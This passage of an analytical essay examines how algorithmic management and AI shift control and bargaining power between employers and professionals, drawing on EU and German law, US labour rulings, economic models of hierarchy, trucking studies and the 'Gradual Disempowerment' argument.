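The EU's strongest rules on algorithmic management protect people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers automated systems whether or not they use AI, and lets only a person suspend or dismiss a worker.

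| | Courier under the directive | Salaried engineer under the GDPR and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scoring | Main criteria of any automated system | Logic of fully automated decisions, and notice of high-risk AI from December 2027 |
| Dismissal | Only a person may decide | Human intervention if software alone decided |
| Reply to a challenge | In writing, within two weeks | General one-month limit for data requests |
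| Taking ratings to a rival | Yes | Mostly only data she supplied herself |
| Changes to the system | Platform must consult representatives | Depends on national law |

The portable ratings might matter most to an engineer because they could raise her outside option, but she has no right to them under the directive. It covers only companies that use automated systems to organise individuals' work, partly online, at a customer's request. Her employer sells software and pays her a salary, so it is not a platform, even if it ranks her work every day. A freelance developer who finds clients through an online platform would be covered. The EU wrote the directive mainly for people in insecure or misclassified work, who needed protection more urgently.

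Most couriers cannot use these rights yet either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and by Simet and Bacciarelli's count, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so on the eve of the deadline. About half of the other 24 states were debating bills, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a state acts, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive in court against a private company. Greece may go further than the directive requires. In November its government put forward a bill that covers AI in the wider labour market as well as platform work (Καμήλαλης, 2026, *Στη Βουλή το νομοσχέδιο για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*).

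### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to extend some protection to ordinary employees through a chapter on algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act. It was due to publish the proposal on 15 December, according to the Slovak news report *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (Teraz.sk, 2026). Unions are asking for the act to be reworked, according to its headline. In August it was still unclear whether the act would be a single directive or several measures, and whether every topic would get new rules (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

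The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding law. In a statement on industriAll Europe's website, it called the Commission's summer proposals "not ambitious enough" and objected that the options often included non-legislative measures. Employers' organisations doubt that new legislation is needed. BusinessEurope (2026) told the Commission that good jobs result from competitiveness, which implies that extra rules could eliminate some of the jobs they are meant to improve. The European Parliament is closer to the unions. Its members asked for human oversight of all workplace decisions, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*.

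Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments, independent human review and the suspension of harmful systems, and to hold employers responsible for software they buy. They argue that a system can satisfy data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They may not get all of this, because unions have other priorities too. EFBWW, the building workers' federation, reported that the main demands at a rally of 800 workers in Brussels on 1 December were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections. The chapter on algorithms could be one of the easier parts to give up in a negotiation over the whole act.

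Any new right is also years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for member states to put it into national law was five years later. At that pace, a salaried engineer could not rely on the Quality Jobs Act until the end of 2031, and her employer may have replaced its scoring tools several times by then.

### Agreement before the software starts

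Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination. Among other matters, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this covers any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 it applied the rule to an Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance. The insurance company's formula would clearly qualify, although it contains no AI. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they typed.

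If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court appoints a neutral chair if the sides cannot agree on one. The members first vote without the chair, who joins a second vote if the first produces no majority. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, but a labour court can set it aside if the committee exceeded its discretion. The employer pays for the procedure.

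A works council's refusal is therefore weaker than a veto. In the earlier example, the insurance company's analysts got 225,000 a year for accepting coaching-only software because they had a veto. If both sides instead expect the committee to allow that software without any payment, the company gains 350,000 a year and the analysts lose 100,000. That is much worse for the analysts than having a veto, but better than consultation, under which they lose 240,000.

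Delay still gives the council something to bargain with. If the committee takes six months, the company loses 175,000, while the staff avoid a cost of 50,000. Both sides would be better off if the company made a single payment between those amounts in return for immediate agreement. Since 2021 councils have also been able to call in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense, which should help the many that lack their own expertise.

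Co-determination also has limits. The works council can restrict what the software records, which slows the capture of know-how, but it cannot stop the company from deciding that it needs fewer analysts. It can insist on a compensation plan for large job cuts. Many smaller German workplaces have no works council.

American unions have a weaker version of this right. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled in 1997 that these included hidden cameras at Colgate-Palmolive. But the employer can usually go ahead once talks deadlock, so a union's refusal only delays the software unless its members are willing to strike. In 2022 the Board's general counsel proposed presuming intrusive monitoring unlawful if it would tend to deter organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

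### Judgement and the right to bargain

Some American professionals cannot use even this weaker right. Federal law explicitly protects "professional employees", so an engineer or analyst who uses judgement in her own work can join a union. But it excludes supervisors, who use "independent judgment" in directing, assigning or disciplining other employees. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who help make and carry out their employer's policies.

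Both exclusions have affected professionals. In the Yeshiva case of 1980, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that full-time professors at a private university in New York were managerial, because they effectively decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. Kentucky River (2001) concerned six nurses at a mental health centre. The Board had decided that ordinary professional judgement in directing less skilled staff did not count as independent judgement, but the court rejected that blanket rule, again five to four. In Germany, by contrast, works councils exclude only a narrow group of senior executives.

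A professional who loses bargaining rights because she uses judgement over others should arguably regain them if software takes over that judgement. The Kentucky River ruling supports this argument, since the court accepted that an employer's detailed orders can reduce the judgement a task requires below the level that makes someone a supervisor. In its 2006 Oakwood Healthcare decision, the Board found that charge nurses who weighed patients' needs against colleagues' skills when assigning work were supervisors. If a program now matches nurses to patients and the charge nurse only reads out the result, she has a good case that she is an employee with bargaining rights.

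Hospitals would reply that she can override the program. Under Oakwood, a detailed policy does not remove independent judgement if the nurse is free to depart from it, so nurses could lose the right to bargain if they get the override that many of them want. Actual practice also matters, and the hospital's software probably logs every override. A charge nurse who overrode the program twice last year would have a stronger case that she is not a supervisor than one who did so every week. Whoever claims that she is a supervisor also bears the burden of proof.

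Even where the argument works, it may not help her much. Suppose a team leader has the same figures as the analyst in the first bargaining example and earns 120. Software then takes over assigning her team's work, which raises the employer's fallback from 0 to 40 and cuts her pay to 100. Because she no longer uses independent judgement, she can join a union, which raises her share of the surplus from 0.5 to 0.7 and her pay to 104. Even if the union won the entire surplus, she would earn only 110, because the change that let her unionise also made her easier to replace.

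The effect would also be small in software teams, where the managerial exclusion is less of an obstacle to unionizing. In Yeshiva, the Supreme Court noted that engineers who lead projects for teams of professionals usually still count as employees, even though they direct and evaluate colleagues. Few engineers belong to unions, but this is mainly for other reasons.

AI agents could affect eligibility to bargain more directly. Federal law defines a supervisor by her authority over other employees, and a program is not an employee. An engineer therefore does not become a supervisor by directing AI agents, however much judgement that takes. A company that replaces its junior engineers with agents might make their former team leaders eligible to bargain, although those leaders would have fewer colleagues to bargain alongside.

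## Whether control concentrates as AI grows more capable

A team leader who directs AI agents instead of junior engineers may have gained control or lost it. She decides more about the code than before, but she has no team to support her when she disagrees with her boss, who can read everything the agents do. People who expect AI to concentrate control usually mean either that fewer people may decide more about how others work, or that leaders may need less consent from the people below them to carry out their plans.

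Control over decisions and the need for workers' consent can each change independently of profits and staff numbers. A law firm that automates its invoices may earn more with fewer people while its lawyers decide as much as before. A hospital chain can let head office set every ward's staffing weights without dismissing anyone or making more money. Control over decisions can also change while the need for consent stays the same. A chief executive who insists on approving every purchase has centralized decisions, but she still needs her engineers to come to work.

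### Answers for staff or reach for bosses

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano explained hierarchies as a way to save on knowledge. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rare ones up to someone who knows more, so that nobody has to learn everything. Junior lawyers and partners often work this way, as do engineers and tech leads. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simplified version with two levels:

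- **z** is the share of problem types a worker learns to handle, starting with the most common.
- **a** is the cost of learning all of them.
- **r** is the share of her problems that she passes up.
- **h** is the time a manager would need if she passed up everything.
- **M** is what a manager costs in pay and training.

The firm chooses z to minimize az + hrM, the cost of the worker's learning plus the cost of the manager's help. One manager can look after 1/(hr) workers. Suppose, for example, that r is (1 − z)², which makes some problems much more frequent than others. The total cost is then lowest when 1 − z = a/(2hM). In the table, M is 1, so a manager costs as much as one worker produces.

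| | a | h | Problem types she handles | Problems she passes up | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tool | 0.5 | 0.625 | 60% | 16% | 10 |
| Finding answers costs half as much | 0.25 | 0.625 | 80% | 4% | 40 |
| Asking the boss takes half the time | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 20% | 64% | 5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 60% | 16% | 20 |

When workers can find answers more easily, they make more decisions themselves and the firm needs fewer managers. If communication becomes easier instead, most decisions move up to managers. In this example the firm then needs more managers, though in the general model the number can rise or fall. In the last row, staff decide exactly as much as they did at the start, although the firm has half as many managers. A flatter company is therefore poor evidence that anyone has gained or lost control.

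Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries, using a 2006 survey of plant managers. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and sales where planning software gave them easier access to company data, while head office decided more where a data network linked the company's sites. Each effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Workers had more freedom over their pace and tasks where the factory floor used design software. They had slightly less where there was a network, but that result was not statistically significant.

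AI can be either kind of tool. An AI assistant that answers a junior analyst's question saves her a trip to her manager. A program that summarises every call and message for a director, then puts her instructions into each employee's task list, extends the director's control. Most of the scoring and scheduling software in offices and hospitals is closer to the second kind. The model also leaves out conflict, since its workers ask for help only because the boss knows more. Managers may also want to make decisions themselves because they don't trust their staff, and cheaper monitoring would let them act on that distrust.

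Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect control to become more centralised. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument by turning local know-how into data that a firm can copy and by letting headquarters process far more of it.

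In their model, a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain, each put effort into the business and later bargain over the proceeds. The value of a manager's effort is multiplied by a factor λ when headquarters runs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters. The part of her incentive that depends on who owns the cafés is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do, so central ownership motivates her more when λ > 1 + 3α. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable for this to hold.

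That comparison applies only if headquarters can obtain her knowledge of the neighbourhood. While only she has that knowledge, the café is worth little without her, and local ownership is better however useful coordination might be. Recording how people work, as Meta tried to do with its engineers, is one way to obtain such knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

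### Who ends up as the expert

Other models add AI to Garicano's hierarchy to study which people move up or down. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI that can do a job by itself with AI that can only advise. If autonomous AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and some people move up into problem-solving. The most knowledgeable gain, because they can direct cheap AI agents, and the least knowledgeable lose. If autonomous AI knows as much as an expert, the weaker experts drop back into routine work. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would help the least knowledgeable most, but total output would be lower than with autonomous AI.

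The weaker experts in this model resemble many middle managers, whose authority depends on knowing somewhat more than the people they supervise. Once an AI can answer the same questions, their staff have less reason to ask them.

AI also makes confident mistakes, which someone has to catch. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, include these mistakes in a similar model and find that the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises as AI improves. In the model, when AI does junior work, the firm hires fewer but better juniors, who can check the output, while its need for experts hardly changes at first. Xu and colleagues cite two studies that fit this early stage. One found that in the American occupations most exposed to AI, early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment held steady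 or rose. The other found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. Senior professionals may therefore be harder to do without for now.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) describes a different sequence, in which managers can supervise more people straight away but later reach a limit. A hypothetical manager who works 40 hours a week might spend three hours on each subordinate's routine work and one on decisions that need her judgement, so she can supervise ten people. If AI removes the three hours, she can supervise 40, but no more until someone or something else takes over the judgement as well. Xu and colleagues disagree about the next few years, and counting how many people each manager supervises should show who is right.

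### What on-board computers did to truck drivers

The best evidence that monitoring can change who controls work comes from American trucking. Baker and Hubbard studied the arrival of on-board computers in the late 1980s and early 1990s in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*. The simpler kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, braking and fuel use. The other kind also let dispatchers track a truck and send messages to its driver.

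Before then, a company could not tell how a distant driver treated its truck. A driver who owned the truck had good reason to look after it. He could also refuse a load, under the industry's custom of "no forced dispatch" for owners, and he could drive away if he disliked the terms, whereas a company driver who quit far from base had to find his own way home. Companies put up with the owners' bargaining power partly because ownership encouraged careful driving, which the computers later let companies monitor.

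The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks into narrow segments, such as long hauls of food in refrigerated trailers from California, and compared changes within each. Driver ownership fell fastest where on-board computers spread fastest, especially on long hauls, where drivers have the most chance to speed and then rest. Firms that hauled petroleum or chemicals had separate reasons to install the computers, and Baker and Hubbard used such differences in cargo to check whether the computers caused the change. They attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers.

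Fuel economy also improved more for company drivers than for owners when their trucks had trip recorders. The extra gain on long hauls was about 0.16 miles per gallon, worth $620 a year for a truck that covered 100,000 miles, so a recorder could pay for itself in ten months.

Baker and Hubbard suggest, but did not test, that something similar was happening in medicine, where closer monitoring by insurers seemed to be turning independent doctors into employees. A salaried analyst is already an employee, and the closest thing she has to a driver's truck is her know-how. The trucking comparison understates the risk to her in one respect, because AI may be able to learn her work, whereas a trip recorder could only check a driver's. It overstates the risk in another respect, because good legal advice is usually harder to define than careful driving, so a law firm may still need a partner whose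 own reputation is at stake.

The study is also limited because it measured ownership, and some drivers may have preferred a steady wage to a truck loan. The effect was smaller between 1992 and 1997. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion study by Baker and Hubbard, examined whether businesses shipping goods used their own trucks or hired a trucking firm. The computers' monitoring features pushed these businesses towards their own trucks, while the features that helped allocate trucks pushed them towards hired ones. The same computer could therefore move work into a company or out of it, depending on which feature mattered more.

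### Agents, reviewers and managers

AI companies have gone furthest in handing professional work to AI. According to an October securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work. The filing also reported that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

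Directing and reviewing AI's work may give engineers more control. But if an engineer needed an hour to check the amount of code she used to write in a day, checking 45 times as much would take 45 hours. She must now read only a small part of it or rely on another AI to read it. Some of the control then passes to whoever decides which changes a person has to review, who could be the engineers themselves or a vice president.

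OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A researcher who mostly monitors runs has presumably lost more bargaining power than one who writes serving code, even if both have the same job title. Neither company's figures measure who chooses projects or who can stop them.

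Large technology firms have also been removing managers. In September 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told each large division to raise its ratio of staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. In August 2025 Google said it had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, though many of those managers had stayed on without a team. Jassy said there was too much bureaucracy and that he wanted staff to decide more for themselves. It is hard to tell from outside whether they do, since a manager's decisions can pass to her former team or to her boss. The cuts can also be explained without AI. Bloom and colleagues, writing before modern AI, already cited research on firms that were removing layers of management, and one study attributed this to competition.

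Middle managers ought to be the best group to study, because they use these systems on their staff and their bosses use them on the managers. The plant managers in Bloom's survey gained from one technology and lost from another, but their software stored records and could not suggest decisions. No study appears to have followed middle managers before and after their company gave AI to both their staff and their superiors. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that open-source programmers with AI spent less time managing projects and more time coding, while ordinary companies often changed their organisation very little. Much of the concentration that the models predict may not have started yet.

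Trials of AI as a manager show one way control could concentrate. In an experiment in Minecraft, the rule-based AI rated almost nobody as advanced. When people do the rating, generous managers in some offices partly offset strict ones in others. If a company replaces them with one program, it applies the same standard to everyone, and whoever sets the threshold decides the pay of people they have never met. Staff may find this fairer, but they can no longer move to a more generous manager.

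### Leaving, competing and checking up

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could just as well spread control. He notes that in a franchise, headquarters holds much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. AI might give the local owner those skills, letting her do without the chain. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task, and points to platforms such as Shopify that let small sellers use advanced logistics and payment tools.

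A tax lawyer with good AI could open her own practice and do work that used to take a department. Even if she stays, having that option helps her in pay talks. But the same AI also gives her employer better options if she leaves, as the shift apps do for hospitals, and that can cancel her gain.

Goldfarb acknowledges that his argument depends on wide access. He expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and thinks competition among several models, along with rules that permit open ones, would limit developers' power. But competition may not make heavy use affordable. In OpenAI's figures, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days. A researcher who left to work alone could not pay that from savings and would need investors, who might want a say in her decisions. A tax lawyer would need to spend far less, so leaving is probably a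 more realistic option for her.

Contracts also restrict leaving. An American employer can often forbid a departing analyst to take client lists, solicit clients or, in many states, work for a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-compete clauses nationally, but a Texas court blocked the rule in 2024 and the agency later stopped defending it. California does not enforce most non-competes, and lawyers' professional rules forbid nearly all such agreements between lawyers. Software engineers in California and lawyers generally are therefore better placed to use AI to leave an employer than, for example, an insurance analyst in Florida.

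Staff could also use AI to check their employer. The insurance analyst scored 73 with 26 active hours and 3 documents, and a colleague with 32 hours and 5 documents would have scored 100. By comparing notes, the two could work out with school algebra that an active hour is worth about 2 points and a document about 8. AI would let people do the same for a formula with dozens of inputs, but they would need scores and data from many more colleagues, which only the employer has in one place. A right to see the data, or a union that collects it, would help them more than a better AI model.

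### Dependence on staff as a check on power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. This need for human labour is an implicit control that works alongside explicit ones such as voting and consumer choice, and people rarely notice it because it has always been there. As AI replaces workers, Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and unions to lose force, and firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that don't. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

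Suppose a company needs 600 of its 1,000 engineers to keep its product running. If 401 refuse to work on a project they think is wrong, the company has to listen. If AI lets 100 engineers do the same job, 901 would have to refuse. The company can then go ahead over the objections of most of its engineers, though nobody voted to give it that power and it may not have dismissed anyone.

If the company then lays off 880 engineers to save money, it has 120 left and needs 100, so any 21 of them acting together can stop it. Leverage has moved to a smaller group, who are probably well paid and chosen partly for their loyalty. They would also know that the company could try to rehire from the 880. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with the point at which the company needs nobody, and they stress that even the people at the top might by then have lost power to AI systems.

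Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. An employee who is well paid but has no say in how their firm is run could experience something like the relative version.

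Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account assumes technology drives change and society just goes along with it. In his reading, every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. Past technologies met organised opposition, and people respond to what they think a technology means as well as to what it does. He expects movements and counter-movements to form, countries to take different paths, and some trends to reverse. Because people act on expectations, the biggest disruption might come before the AI does, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. He calls such a disruption a social singularity.

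The protest at Meta partly supports him, since the concessions it won are the kind of braking he says the scenario omits. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people would not notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture on which resistance depends. They disagree with him over whether opposition can keep up, and one successful petition at a company that still needed its engineers cannot settle that.

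Expectations about AI can also work against employees. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", where firms and students stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have. If this explains part of the fall in junior hiring, there will be fewer senior professionals in ten years, whether or not AI can replace them. Those who remain might have a very strong bargaining position, but that would give their employers a strong reason to automate their work next.

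### Signs that would tell

Headcounts and profits will not settle the matter, but firms already hold records that could.

| What to measure | If control is concentrating | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| What a local manager may spend or hire without approval | The limit falls where AI gives head office more data | It stays the same or rises |
| Who can change a score's weights or a review rule | Fewer people, further from the work | Teams or their representatives can |
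| Overrides of the software | They become rarer even when the software is wrong | They follow its mistakes |
| Output during a strike or mass refusal | It hardly falls | It falls as much as it used to |
| Professionals who leave to set up on their own | Few go, or most soon return | More go, and clients follow them |

The first measure is the easiest, because Bloom and colleagues have already asked plant managers how much they could invest without head office's permission, and researchers could ask department heads in banks, hospitals and software firms the same question every year. The fourth is harder because professionals seldom strike, but hospitals and some public offices would provide cases.

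*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* proposes recording how often each supervisor makes decisions, how long she spends reviewing them, how many people report to her and how the decisions turn out, both before and after AI takes over the routine work. The records would also need to include each task's difficulty, because firms may give their best supervisors the hardest work, which would make a plain comparison misleading. If review time per person stays about the same, supervisors are still exercising judgement and there is a limit to how many people each can control. If it falls towards zero while the number of people per supervisor keeps rising, either the staff or the software is making the decisions. The override records would help to show which.
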